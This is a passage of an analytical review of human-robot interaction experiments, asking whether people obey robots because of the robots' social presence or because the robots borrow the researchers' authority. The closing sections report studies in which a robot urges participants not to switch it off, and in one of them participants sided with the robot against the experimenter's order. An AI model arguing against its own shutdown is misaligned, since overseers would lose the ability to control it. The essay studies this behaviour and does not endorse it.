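The main objection to treating participants' behaviour as obedience to machines is that, in all these experiments, they agreed to take part in research before any machine asked them for anything. Orne's volunteers had worked for hours at pointless additions with no machine involved. On this view, a robot that says "the experiment requires that you continue" is only passing on an instruction from people the volunteer has already agreed to help, and its authority comes from them.

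Details of Orne's work strengthen the objection. In his addition task, the experimenter was not in the room and nobody urged participants to go on. Someone could watch them through a one-way screen, but removing it made little difference. So people persisted with almost no social presence. Orne thought that the phrase "This is an experiment" made nearly any request from a reputable investigator legitimate. He saw such a wide range of unquestioned requests elsewhere only in relationships of complete authority, such as some between parents and children or doctors and patients.

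Orne also described an experiment he had run with Karl Scheibe on the trappings of research. In sensory deprivation studies, people who spend hours cut off from sights and sounds report strange effects. Orne and Scheibe kept the trappings of such studies but left out the deprivation. Participants spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button". The other ten participants had no button and knew they were a control group. On 13 of 14 measures, the group with the button differed from the controls in the direction expected from real deprivation, though only six of the differences passed a lenient statistical test.

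Like the panic button, a robot that sits on a desk and insists that a volunteer continue may give a strong hint about what the researchers want to know. The cover story in Manitoba, that the researchers were testing the robot's speech recognition and "situational artificial intelligence", added another hint. A helpful volunteer who believed this story had good reason to argue with the robot and offer it compromises, because that would test it properly. Cormier and colleagues took the arguing as a sign that people treated the robot like a person, but the volunteers could also have been trying to be diligent.

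If the objection is right, people should also do more for research they consider important, whoever is asking. Orne made this prediction in a footnote, and a much later experiment supports it. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, examined how a science's standing affects people's willingness to do harm for it. PsyPost (2022) reports that 198 postgraduates had to assign negative descriptions to social groups. Those who thought they were advancing neuroscience completed more trials than those who thought they were advancing social science, without any machine having to seem more present or more senior.

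Several of the robot results fit borrowed authority well. If a machine only passes on the researchers' wishes, a server should do about as well as a humanoid, and an animated instructor about as well as an actor reading out the same creativity test. The equal rates in the Polish shock experiment also fit, since the same university backed both the robot and the professor.

Borrowed authority makes it harder to explain why volunteers in Manitoba obeyed the man more than the Nao robot. The same laboratory wanted the same data in both cases, so volunteers should have obeyed both equally if they were only passing on its requests. The robot may have borrowed less authority because it was itself on trial, and volunteers could dismiss its orders as a fault. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on the researchers' own cover story, and no group worked with a robot introduced as an established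 colleague.

Orne's findings also do not show that the robot contributed nothing. His participants had not asked to leave, whereas the paper says that the 46 per cent in the Manitoba study carried on "even after indicating that they wanted to quit". The Manitoba volunteers knew that they could stop whenever they wanted. Something in the prods brought them back to work, but it need not have been the robot. In the online study by Alexander Haslam and his co-authors, many people finished an unpleasant task with only written prods on a screen, although the tasks are too different to compare the rates directly.

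### What the volunteers said

The volunteers' remarks offer another way to test the objection. They should have explained their behaviour by referring to the robot if it had authority of its own, and worried about the researchers if it was a messenger.

Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76 per cent of participants who worked with the robot considered it a legitimate authority. But they found it hard to say why, and by "legitimate" they may have meant only that the researchers had put it in charge. The researchers would have learned more by asking who had given the robot the right to decide when participants could stop.

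People's behaviour when they refused suggests that the robot's authority came from the researchers. After a refusal, the robot announced that it was notifying the lead researcher that the experiment was over, and several volunteers seemed nervous or guilty. One protested, "No! Don't tell him that! Jim, I didn't mean that", and added that they had not wanted to stop the research. The volunteer apologised to the robot by name, as one would to someone who was there and might be offended, which suggests social presence. But they were alarmed that a person would hear about the refusal and that the study would suffer, which suggests borrowed authority and a wish to be a good subject.

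Cormier and colleagues themselves suggested that volunteers may have come to see a person, not the robot, as the one in charge. Schneeberger and colleagues, summarising the Manitoba experiments, say that participants felt committed to the human experimenter but not to the robot. Some volunteers also guessed, correctly, that somebody was controlling the Nao from another room, so to them the orders came from a person.

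Volunteers complained to the robot more crudely than to the man, sometimes swearing, which suggests that it had less standing. Milgram's participants were likewise rougher with the ordinary man than with the experimenter. The robot may have had a fair amount of social presence but little rank, since people can swear at someone whose presence they feel. But people also swear at printers, so swearing alone doesn't establish social presence.

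On balance, the remarks suggest that at least some volunteers obeyed because the robot borrowed authority from the researchers, though a few reported comments cannot show how many. A direct test would need one group that was shown a printed card with the same four sentences when they tried to quit, and another whose robot had no evident connection with the researchers. The card group would show how much of the 46 per cent the laboratory can produce without any robot. The second group is harder to arrange in a laboratory, because anyone who signs a consent form has already met the researchers.

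## Body, distance and voice: changing presence while the role stays the same

Researchers can test the effect of social presence by keeping a machine's role and words the same and changing only how near or how lifelike it is. Bainbridge and colleagues did this in an experiment that *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* later used as a model. Participants did simple book-moving tasks with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. Most of its requests were ordinary, but it also asked people to throw books into a bin.

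People were more likely to throw books away when the robot was in the room than when the same robot appeared on video, but they readily greeted it and did the ordinary tasks in both conditions. The ordinary tasks could hardly have shown a difference, because someone who has agreed to help move books will usually move them. This is the same kind of ceiling effect as in the Polish shock experiment. More people hesitate before throwing a book away, which leaves room for the robot's presence to affect what they do.

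Pointing can be hard to follow on a flat screen, so some people may have been unsure what the robot on video was asking them to do. To check this, the researchers gave another group extra three-dimensional information that made the robot's gestures clear. This group was also less likely to throw the books away than people who had the robot in the room.

The robot in the room may have felt more like someone who would mind a refusal. But the researchers used the odd request to test trust, which suggests another explanation. When a robot tells people to bin a book, they have to decide whether the instruction is intended or a mistake. A robot in the same room as the books may seem to know more about the situation than one on a monitor. In that case, the robot's presence helped by adding to its authority of knowledge.

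People also kept further away from the robot when it was in the room. They may have been polite, or they may have just left space around it as they would around furniture.

### A real robot and a nearby robot

"Physical presence" can mean that a machine is a physical object or that it is in the same room as the person. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, tried to separate the two. In their first study, they compared a robot with an animated character and found that people engaged with and perceived the two differently. After a second study, they attributed these differences to the robot being a physical object and suggested that people would react much the same way to a robot in another place.

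In the book experiment, people were less willing to follow the robot's odd request when it appeared on video than when it was in the room, which suggests that distance matters even when the robot is real. Kidd and Breazeal's finding, taken alone, would mean that distance hardly matters, but both findings can be right because Kidd and Breazeal studied perceptions and engagement rather than compliance. People could think as well of a robot on a screen as of one in the room and still be less likely to do what it asks.

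Much of the evidence that physical robots have more social presence comes from ratings. For example, *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* cites a 2006 study by Wainer and colleagues in which people rated a physical robot as more enjoyable than a non-physical one, and as more watchful of what they were doing. People could have rated it as more watchful because it felt like company or because they felt monitored.

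Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, in *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, measured performance instead. They gave 100 people puzzles to solve. Some got no advice or random advice, and the rest got advice from a robot tutor by voice alone, on video or in person. People learned more when the robot was physically present. They may have followed more of its advice or just paid more attention to it. Either way, good advice helps the person who takes it, so following it differs from giving in to a request one would rather refuse.

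### A coach that keeps asking

The two experiments in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* are closer to the Manitoba sessions, because the machine keeps asking people to continue after they have tried to stop. In the first, 60 people from a university campus in the American Midwest practised finding hostile vehicles in low-resolution radar images. An experimenter told them to practise until they felt ready for a test, introduced a coach called Alex, and left the room. After each image, the coach told them how many vehicles they had found. There was no test, because the researchers wanted to see how long people would go on practising once they had asked to move on.

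After every 25 images, the screen showed a score slightly above the pass mark of 850 points, however well the participant had done. Participants could ask to move on at that point, or at any other time by pressing a button. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising. The first time, the coach said only "Please continue with practice." The second time, the coach added that their performance could be improved. The third time, the coach conceded that their performance was adequate. The fourth time, the coach conceded that it was sufficient but called it "absolutely essential" to continue. Participants could ignore any of these prompts. Their fifth request ended the practice, and the researchers measured compliance as the time between the first request and the fifth.

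The coach was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba. Each coach was either beside the participant or on live video from the next room, which made six groups of ten people. The Roomba had a printed shell and a camera on top to make people less likely to think of it as a vacuum cleaner. Both robots ran without a human operator and used the same synthetic voice. The woman was one of the researchers. All three coaches followed the same script and ignored any question it did not cover.

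The table shows the average extra practice in this experiment and in a second one with military cadets. The human-likeness scores are based on a database that rates robots' appearance from 0 to 100.

| Coach | Human-likeness | Civilians: seconds | Civilians: images | Cadets: seconds | Cadets: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | – | 1,292 | 86 | 1,656 | 121 |
| Nao | 46 | 574 | 28 | 527 | 29 |
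| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 588 | 32 | 685 | 42 |
| Baxter, a large humanoid | 27 | not tested | not tested | 469 | 33 |

The civilians practised for an average of 936 extra seconds with a coach in the room and 700 with a coach on video. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large slightly more than one time in 20. Adjusting for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop brought that probability just below one in 20, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The number of extra images did not differ reliably between room and video.

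The gap of almost four minutes is about a third of the 12-minute gap between the woman and the robots. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of having the coach in the room runs from roughly zero to eight minutes. A study would need about 60 people in the room and 60 on video to have a four in five chance of detecting a four-minute effect, and this one had 30 in each group. The data therefore fit a moderate effect of presence about as well as a negligible one.

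Unlike Milgram's telephone version, this design kept surveillance the same, because the coach commented on every image whether it was in the room or on the screen. If the four-minute difference is real, it is more likely to be due to presence than surveillance.

The experiment could also have underestimated the effect. A coach on live video still has a face or a body, speaks aloud and responds at once, so it probably loses only part of its social presence. The researchers also left out seven people who did not finish within the hour, some of whom may have been the most compliant. If more of them had a coach in the room than on video, excluding them would have made the gap smaller.

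It is also unclear whether the effect applies to robots. The averages for room and video combine all three coaches, and a third of the participants had the human coach, so she could account for much of the four-minute difference. The researchers found no reliable sign that being in the room mattered more for some coaches than for others, but with ten people in each group they would probably have missed such a pattern.

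### A robot as tall as a man

The Nao and the Roomba are small and rather cute, so the researchers wondered whether a more imposing machine would do better. Earlier work had linked people's size to how formidable they seem, and police officers' size to whether the public complies with them. In the second experiment, the researchers added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The participants were 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, and every coach was in the room with them.

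Cadets did not practise longer with Baxter than with the smaller robots. They practised for 469 extra seconds with Baxter, 527 with the Nao and 685 with the Roomba, and none of the differences between robots was reliable. This is stronger evidence than the much smaller Manitoba comparison of different machines. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Baxter's effect runs from about five minutes less than the Nao's to three minutes more. Cadets practised almost 19 minutes longer with the woman who coached them than with the Nao, so making a robot as tall as a person clearly does not close most of the gap between robot and human.

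The Roomba's results are also evidence against an effect of human-likeness. The Nao scored 46 for human-likeness and the Roomba almost zero, yet the cadets practised longer with the Roomba. That difference could be due to chance, but the Nao is unlikely to have a large advantage. By the same 95 per cent standard, its true advantage is at most about a minute and a quarter of practice.

Social presence may still matter. The robots looked different but had the same voice and script, and the researchers suggest that participants may therefore have credited them with much the same kind of mind. The researchers didn't ask participants how human-like each robot seemed. The results are good evidence that a robot's shape matters little when its voice and behaviour stay the same, but they don't show what a more responsive robot could achieve.

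The participants worked about as accurately for the robots as for the woman, but the cadets spent longer on each image with the Nao (19 seconds) than with the woman (14 seconds). Practice is a simpler possible explanation than lower motivation, which Maj suggested for the slower file renaming in Poland. People became faster as they went on, and those with the woman continued for much longer, so more of their images came from later in the session.

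### Whether anyone accepted the coach's authority

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* suggests that the robots may have achieved so little because participants did not recognise or accept the coach's delegated authority. The experimenter had told them that the coach was there to help them learn a difficult task, but several complained afterwards that its feedback had not helped much. People tend to be less tolerant of mistakes by machines than by other people, so unhelpful feedback may have damaged the robots' standing in particular.

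Another reason to think the coach had little authority over when to stop is that the experimenter had told participants to practise until they themselves felt ready. A participant who moved on to the test against the coach's advice was still following the experimenter's instructions. Alex's job as coach was to give feedback. Milgram's experimenter explicitly gave an ordinary man the power to choose the shocks, but Alex never received such power.

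The coach's authority of knowledge was weak too. Participants could see from their on-screen score that they would pass, and by the third prompt the coach agreed that they were good enough. After that, they had only the coach's word that more practice was essential. A coach who warned of an unusually difficult test would have had a much better claim to know something they didn't.

But the woman had the same job, gave the same feedback and contradicted the same score, and people still practised more than twice as long with her as with the robots. A lack of delegated authority might explain why the robots did badly, but not, by itself, why she did so much better. The researchers propose that the usual social cues and norms between people made up for her unhelpful feedback. If so, the gap between human and robot coaches comes mostly from social presence.

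Authority could also account for some of the gap. The woman who coached the civilians worked on the study, and participants may have guessed this. The woman who coached the cadets was in her fourth year at the military academy, while most of the participants were in their first. She therefore outranked most of them, whereas the robots had no rank.

The cadets' results are at least consistent with that explanation. The cadets, who had military training, practised no longer for the robots than the civilians did, averaging 561 extra seconds compared with 581. If they had seen a robot coach as part of the chain of command, they should have obeyed it more than the civilians did. They practised about six minutes longer for their human coach than the civilians did for theirs, but that difference could be chance, and the coaches were different women, so it is only weak evidence that rank mattered.

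If people continue because they don't want to upset a robot, agreeable people, who value getting along with others, should be more likely to comply. Among the 40 civilians with a robot coach, however, agreeableness did not reliably predict compliance, while conscientiousness did. The researchers first took this as a sign that a work ethic, rather than a wish to avoid conflict, kept people going. But conscientiousness did not predict compliance among the 71 cadets with robot coaches. The groups are too small for either result to be secure, but there is no sign here that people continued in order to spare a robot's feelings.

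That makes one of the paper's practical suggestions doubtful, namely that designers who want people to comply less with a robot could remind them it has no feelings that a refusal could hurt. Such a reminder would work on people who comply out of consideration for the robot, but it would have little effect on someone who keeps practising because the task seems worth doing well or because the researchers seem to want it.

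Participants kept practising for about ten minutes after they first asked to stop, even when the coach was a robot. Those ten minutes can't be treated as a measure of the robots' influence, because the experiments had no group without a coach. The researchers say that such a group would show how long people carry on unsupervised, but that the experimenter would probably still influence them. Participants seemed unaware that the experimenter was watching them through a webcam, and some talked back to the robot in strong language. This suggests they were probably not performing for an observer, although Orne's volunteers had also kept going without an audience.

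### A shorter robot that got more answers

If height gives robots authority as it often does people, a taller machine should get more compliance. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, tested this with a robot that looked nothing like a person. They built a wheeled table from stackable modules, so they could make it 95 or 132 centimetres tall without changing anything else.

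The 44 students who took part first spent about ten minutes on a computer task. A researcher then told them the experiment was over and went to get approval for their course credit. While they waited in an armchair, the table rolled in, stopped 110 centimetres away and presented a tablet. Text on the tablet invited them to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire, which they could stop after every 25 questions. The table did not speak, and a hidden researcher steered it with a games controller.

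Seventeen of the 22 people who met the short table picked up the tablet, as did 15 of the 22 who met the tall one, a difference that chance easily explains. But people answered an average of 133 questions for the short table and 81 for the tall one. Adjusted for participants' height and age, this difference is at the edge of statistical significance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to about 105 questions.

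Participants also rated the tall table as causing more discomfort than the short one, at 2.74 compared with 1.87 on a nine-point scale, though this difference is also of borderline statistical significance. Ratings of warmth and competence were almost identical for the two tables. In interviews, people more often called the short table cute or engaging, and the tall one weird or scary. Faber and colleagues suggest that compliance with robotic objects may depend less on power than on simpler reactions such as finding them cute.

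The discomfort ratings suggest that presence may not always increase compliance. After a participant picked up the tablet, the table moved back and waited in the room until they were done. A tall table may be harder to ignore than a short one, but someone who finds it unsettling has a reason to finish quickly. This fits the finding that height made little difference to whether people started and more to how long they continued. The experiment is worth repeating with a table that leaves the room after delivering the tablet.

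None of the participants attributed their choice to the robot's characteristics. They spoke of wanting to help, being curious, or having an exam to study for. Their answers do not rule out an effect of height, but they suggest why so many picked up the tablet. They were in a robotics laboratory, waiting for credit, and the questionnaire obviously came from the people who ran it. The table had little authority of its own, but participants may have associated it with the laboratory's authority. That would have been equally true at either height, so it cannot explain the gap.

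Height seems to work differently when a robot visibly represents a person. Faber and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Rae, Takayama and Mutlu of telepresence robots, which let someone talk and move around in a distant place. When the robot was shorter than the participant, its operator had less authority and the participant felt more dominant. Height may strengthen authority that people already recognise in the operator, whereas a table has no such authority. That would also fit Baxter's poor result. But the three studies used very different machines and tasks, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

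The cadets' first few minutes with Baxter are weak evidence that they were uneasy. Before it had urged them to continue, they spent 19 seconds on each image, compared with 26 for those with the Nao. They may have been hurrying to get away from it. But uneasy people might also be expected to ask to stop sooner, and the cadets with Baxter did not reliably do so.

### Looking, pointing and moving closer

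A robot's behaviour may matter more than its shape or size. In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) studied how a robot could use its voice and body to persuade people. They had in mind robots that act as diet coaches or direct people out of a burning building. According to *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, people followed the robot's suggestions more when it used gaze, gestures and physical closeness than when it used only vocal cues.

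This result concerns behaviour, and the robot's presence changed while its role stayed the same. It is also better evidence for presence than the comparison of the Nao with the Roomba, because looking at someone and moving towards them are signs of taking notice, while having arms and a head is not. But a suggestion is easier to accept than an order to carry on with a dull task. A robot that looks and points at the right moments may also seem to know what it is talking about, so the extra compliance could partly come from authority of knowledge.

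Faber and colleagues also summarise two experiments on how a robot's expressions affect compliance. In a 2016 study by Wills and colleagues, people were more willing to donate when a robot's gaze and facial expressions responded appropriately to its surroundings. A robot needs no authority to ask for a donation, so this is fairly good evidence that responsiveness can increase compliance. In a 2012 study by Moshkina, people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when it showed nervousness or fear. This might be because the robot had more social presence, but its apparent fear also gave people a reason to believe that the danger was real.

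A more sociable manner does not always increase compliance, either. Goetz and colleagues (2003), also cited in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, found that people complied more with a robot when its manner suited the seriousness of the task. A cheerful robot should therefore get less compliance in a serious job, whereas if presence alone determined compliance, the livelier robot should have had the advantage in every task. People seem to judge whether a robot is behaving properly for its role, so it is difficult to change its manner without also changing how well it seems to fit that role.

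### What a voice adds

A voice can make even a machine without a body seem to have a mind. In four experiments, people were more likely to mistake a computer-generated script for a person's words when they heard it in a humanlike voice. Removing the voice and leaving only text made people more likely to mistake a person for a machine. These judgements about who or what produced the words don't show that people would do more of what a voice asked.

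The kind of voice probably matters as well. Natural speech varies in pitch, loudness and speed, and a flat synthetic voice lacks much of that variation. In the coaching study, the researchers gave the robots a synthetic voice so that people would be less inclined to treat them as human, while the woman used her own. This difference may account for some of the 12-minute gap between her and the robots. It could also be why the Nao did no better than the Roomba, if participants were responding to what they heard, since the two robots sounded exactly the same.

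However, a machine can get people to comply without speaking. The table in Faber and colleagues' experiment was silent, and 32 of 44 people picked up its tablet. The experiment doesn't show how many would have done so if the request had been spoken.

Comparing a spoken request with a written one does not isolate social presence, because the two differ in other ways. A spoken request arrives at the speaker's pace and seems to call for an answer, whereas people can skim a written one or leave it until later. A voice also conveys age, confidence and perhaps rank. A childlike voice, like that of the Manitoba robot, may seem both friendlier and less authoritative. Writing can have an authority of its own, since official notices usually come in print.

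A useful experiment would therefore keep the words and the named sender the same, and compare text, a flat voice and a natural voice. If participants complied more with the flat voice than with text, that might only mean people find speech harder to ignore. If they complied more with the natural voice than with the flat one, social presence would be a more likely cause, provided that they did not also rate the natural voice as more expert or more senior. The coaching task would suit this experiment well because it measures compliance in minutes and does not depend on the coach having a body.

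## The same robot as boss or as helper: changing authority while the body stays the same

If people follow a robot because of its position, the same robot should have more influence as a boss than as an assistant. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested this at the University of Toronto with Pepper, the humanoid model that later supervised file renaming in Poland. They expected the robot to be more persuasive when it was in charge, but it was less persuasive.

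Thirty-two people aged 18 to 41 did attention and memory tasks. In one, they listened to a list of directions, such as up, left and down, and worked out where on a grid the directions led. Each participant gave an answer, heard a suggestion from Pepper, and then gave a final answer. The researchers scored persuasion by how much participants changed their answers after the suggestion. According to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, the suggestion was always correct and each person started with $10, which could grow or shrink with their performance. Ignoring the robot therefore tended to cost people money.

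### The role and the money

Saunderson distinguishes two kinds of authority in University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*. Formal authority comes from a role, such as boss, teacher or parent, so it is much the same as authority of position. Real authority comes from controlling decisions, often about rewards and punishments. People can yield to it without believing that the other party is entitled to be followed, as when they hand their wallets to a mugger.

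To vary formal authority, the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to a session that Pepper ran alone. It called them in, asked them to sit down and explained what to do. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that Saunderson watched by camera as people looked around for a human, and that most were visibly uncomfortable for 30 seconds to two minutes. With the other half, Saunderson acted as the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper.

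The researchers varied real authority within each session. Everyone did a set of three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper taking money away for wrong ones. People took its advice more when it offered rewards. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. If participants thought the robot's answer was safer than their own, they would choose it more often when a reward was at stake.

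That explanation does not require authority. Pepper also controlled the money in both rounds, so the experiment compares rewards with penalties and does not show how persuasive a robot with no control over money would have been. The university's account puts the reward round first. If everyone did the rounds in that order, participants also had more practice by the time they faced penalties and may have trusted their own answers more.

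Other experiments suggest that robots influence people more reliably with rewards than with penalties. In their review *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024) conclude that the power to reward generally increases a robot's influence, while the evidence on punishment is mixed. Jois and Wagner found that people complied less with punishment from a robot than from a human. But Rea and colleagues found that a robot coach that used harsh language made people exercise harder, although they thought it less friendly.

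### What the figures for men and women can support

As a helper, Pepper was about 60 per cent persuasive with both men and women. When it was in charge, the figure fell to about 45 per cent for women and 25 per cent for men. Saunderson was most surprised by the difference between the sexes, because earlier work on persuasion by robots had mostly found none.

Sixteen people interacted with each version of the robot, so if the sexes were evenly split, each of these percentages comes from about eight people. The overall drop from helper to boss was about 25 percentage points. If individual persuasion scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for scores in this range, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that drop would run from roughly 3 to 47 points. That is reasonable evidence that the role made some difference, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

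The claim that men resist a robot boss more than women do is much less secure. The drop was 35 points for men and 15 points for women, but under the same assumption, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is more than 40 points in either direction. An experiment would need several times as many people to establish the difference.

### Whether people resented the robot or just didn't accept it

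Saunderson and Nejat suggest that participants may not have seen Pepper as a legitimate authority. Saunderson told Popular Science that legitimacy requires a sense of shared identity, and trust that the person in charge can achieve a common goal. Participants had little basis for either with a robot, and many had probably never met a social robot before.

This can explain why Pepper's advice did not count for more when it was in charge, but it does not easily explain why the advice counted for less. If people simply dismissed the robot's claim to be in charge, they should have treated its advice much like the helper's. Either they must have held something against the robot in charge, or the helper had some other advantage.

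The researchers also offer other explanations. Participants may have found the robot's behaviour dominant, or felt that it threatened their autonomy, and asserted themselves by ignoring its advice. Some called the robot in charge "inhuman" or "creepy". Saunderson also cites a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority, though he calls his own account of the men's reactions a bit speculative.

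However, Pepper was not especially bossy. In a recording Hopkin played on Scientific American's podcast (*To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*), the robot says, "Personally I counted seven police stations", and asks for a final guess. The threat of losing money was harsher, but people with the helper faced penalties too. Participants' unease may have come more from being alone with a robot when they had expected a person.

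Later experiments support the idea that legitimacy matters. In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported three preregistered experiments in which a total of 431 people decided how to allocate resources under uncertainty. In the first two, either a robot or a human controlled final decisions and bonuses. The researchers made that power seem legitimate or illegitimate by describing the leader's competence and the fairness of the procedure, or they gave no explanation. People complied more with a robot when its power seemed legitimate. In the third experiment, participants saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human one, which statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot.

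Telling people that a robot is competent gives them a reason to accept it as a leader, but also a reason to think its judgement is better than theirs. Someone who then follows the robot may be relying on its knowledge without granting it any right to decide. Telling people that the robot was chosen by a fair procedure avoids this problem, because a fair choice doesn't imply that the robot is knowledgeable.

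### The experimenter who asked for Pepper's opinion

The helper did have another advantage in the human experimenter beside it. In Hopkin's recording of a helper session, the experimenter hears the participant's first guess and then asks, "Ok, and Pepper, what do you think?" The question treats the robot's opinion as worth hearing, so a participant who wanted to be a good subject could reasonably infer that the experimenter wanted them to consider it. He was also there to see whether they did.

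On this reading, the experiment compared a robot that had to establish its own authority with one that borrowed some from a person, rather than comparing a robot with authority to one without it. *Authoritative Robots* similarly argues that people will see robots that run experiments as authoritative only if someone first introduces them as legitimate experimenters or connects them to a human authority.

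Borrowed authority cannot fully explain the difference, because participants must have realised that somebody at the university had put Pepper in charge. But that person was out of sight and never endorsed any particular answer. The researchers could have tested how much the endorsement mattered by having Saunderson introduce the helper and then leave, so that Pepper offered its suggestions unprompted. If the helper had still been more persuasive than the robot in charge, resentment of a robot boss would be a better explanation.

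It is also unclear whether an experimenter's authority should extend to the answers. An experimenter is entitled to tell people where to sit and when to start, and everyone in Pepper's sessions completed the study. But being in charge doesn't make anyone better at counting police stations. It may even make people distrust the advice, since they don't expect an examiner to give away the right answer and may suspect a trick when one seems to. A helper has an obvious reason to offer hints. In the Manitoba sessions, the robot experimenter asked people to carry on with the task, which is much more clearly within an experimenter's authority.

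### A supervisor in name only

A much larger experiment, reported in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), avoided the problem of a human in the room by changing little more than one word in the instructions. In it, 292 students collected parts for remote-control devices with a partner called Chip. The student read out each item on a list, Chip said which drawer it was in, and the student put it in a bin on Chip's tray. Written instructions described Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

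Chip was either a man, a human-like robot with a face, hair and a baseball cap, or a machine-like robot in a silver casing. The two robots were the same machine with different coverings. The man who played the human Chip also controlled and spoke for the robots. He did not know which status the instructions had given Chip, so he could not act more like a boss with some students than with others.

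The task included five problems, such as a drawer with too few bright green connectors. Hinds and colleagues measured reliance by whether students consulted Chip about these problems when the robot had better information. Afterwards, students filled in a questionnaire on how responsible they felt for the task and how much credit and blame their partner deserved. The table gives the averages for the two robots combined. Reliance is on a five-point scale, and the other measures are on seven-point scales.

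| Chip's description | Reliance | Own responsibility | Credit to Chip | Blame to Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| Robot peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Robot subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Human supervisor | 4.69 | 4.95 | 4.35 | 3.50 |
| Human peer | 4.81 | 4.85 | 4.76 | 3.12 |
| Human subordinate | 4.69 | 4.65 | 4.51 | 3.20 |

Students did not rely more on the robot when the instructions called it their supervisor. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of this label runs from about 0.4 points less reliance to 0.1 points more, so any increase was small. Students already consulted the robot most of the time, which left limited room for an increase. They gave robot supervisors reliably less credit and more blame than other robots.

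The title did not increase reliance on the man either, which suggests that the problem was the title and not people's reluctance to accept a robot as a supervisor. Chip's job was the same whatever the instructions called it. Even the supervisor carried the tray and answered questions while the student read the list and set the pace. When students rated how much of a leading role they had been given, those with a supervisor scored only about one point lower on a seven-point scale than those with a subordinate.

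Hinds and colleagues compare the blame placed on supervisors to the comic strip *Dilbert*, in which the boss gets no credit and causes most of the problems. They suggest that people may react badly to supervisors who lack the skills or authority their position requires. That could also apply to Pepper, which had the title of experimenter but, to many participants, no obvious qualification for it.

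Students felt less responsible for the task when Chip was a human-like robot (4.64) than when it was a machine-like one (5.02), but they did not reliably consult the human-like robot more. They consulted the man slightly more than the robots (4.73 compared with 4.50). People can feel less responsible beside a human-like machine without being more willing to do what it says, so researchers can't substitute one measure for the other.

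### When a human and a robot disagree

Unlike Pepper and Chip, the robot in *He said, she said, it said* (Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović, 2017) gave participants instructions that conflicted with a human experimenter's. The researchers varied whether the experimenter had high or low authority, and whether the robot belonged to the participant's group or was neutral.

Neither change had an overall effect on most of what participants did. They typically followed the robot on small matters, such as moving from one chair to another, but not on important ones, such as how to do a simulated task of diagnosing and talking to patients. Importance may not be the only reason. Choosing a chair takes no expertise, but participants had good reason to think that a researcher knew more than the robot about the medical task.

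One notable exception came at the end, when the experimenter told participants to turn the robot off and the robot told them not to. They sided with the robot when it belonged to their group and the experimenter had low authority. This suggests that people can follow a robot over a person with little authority, but the robot's rank had not changed. Its advantage was that participants saw it as one of them, which is closer to liking or social presence than to authority. The effect could also easily be chance, because it appeared in only one combination of conditions and on one of several measures.

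In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) gave power to either a human or a robot and concluded that robots in power can influence decisions more than humans do. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises the study as finding that people were significantly more influenced by whichever of their two teammates had authority.

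This result can be consistent with the Toronto result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The 2023 experiment compared a robot with a human teammate when one had power and the other did not. Saunderson and Nejat compared a robot in charge with the same robot as a helper. A robot boss could easily have more influence than a powerless human and still be less persuasive than a robot helper with a human experimenter beside it.

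### Title, power and backing

Researchers have called all of these treatments authority or power, but the treatments give people different reasons to comply. A title such as "supervisor" gives people a reason only if they believe it comes with some right to decide. The students who worked with Chip saw no sign of such a right beyond the written instructions, so the title's small effect on how much they relied on their partner is unsurprising.

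People may follow a robot that decides their bonus because they want the money, even if they think it has no right to be in charge. In their 2024 review, Hou and colleagues distinguish power from authority, which they treat as the part of power that people accept. An experiment that increases a robot's influence by giving it power therefore may not show that anyone perceives it as an authority. Researchers could check whether people do by removing the robot's control over the bonus halfway through while leaving it in its role. People who followed it only for the money should then stop, while those who accepted its position should continue.

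A human's backing can increase a robot's influence even when the robot has a humble role, which is probably why the "helper" condition in Toronto was not a low-authority one. The robot can lose that backing when the human disagrees with it, as presumably happened in Sembroski and colleagues' experiment, where the experimenter contradicted the robot.

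## A robot that asks not to be switched off: presence without authority

In another group of experiments, the person is in charge and the robot can only object. It might plead with someone who is about to switch it off, or protest when someone tells it to do something. The robot has no authority over the person, so anyone who gives way is unlikely to be deferring to its position. These experiments therefore come closer than most to testing social presence without authority.

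### Hesitating at the dial

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. The robot suggested colours, and the researchers varied how good its suggestions were and how agreeably it made them. The agreeable version asked whether it could make a suggestion, while the other insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

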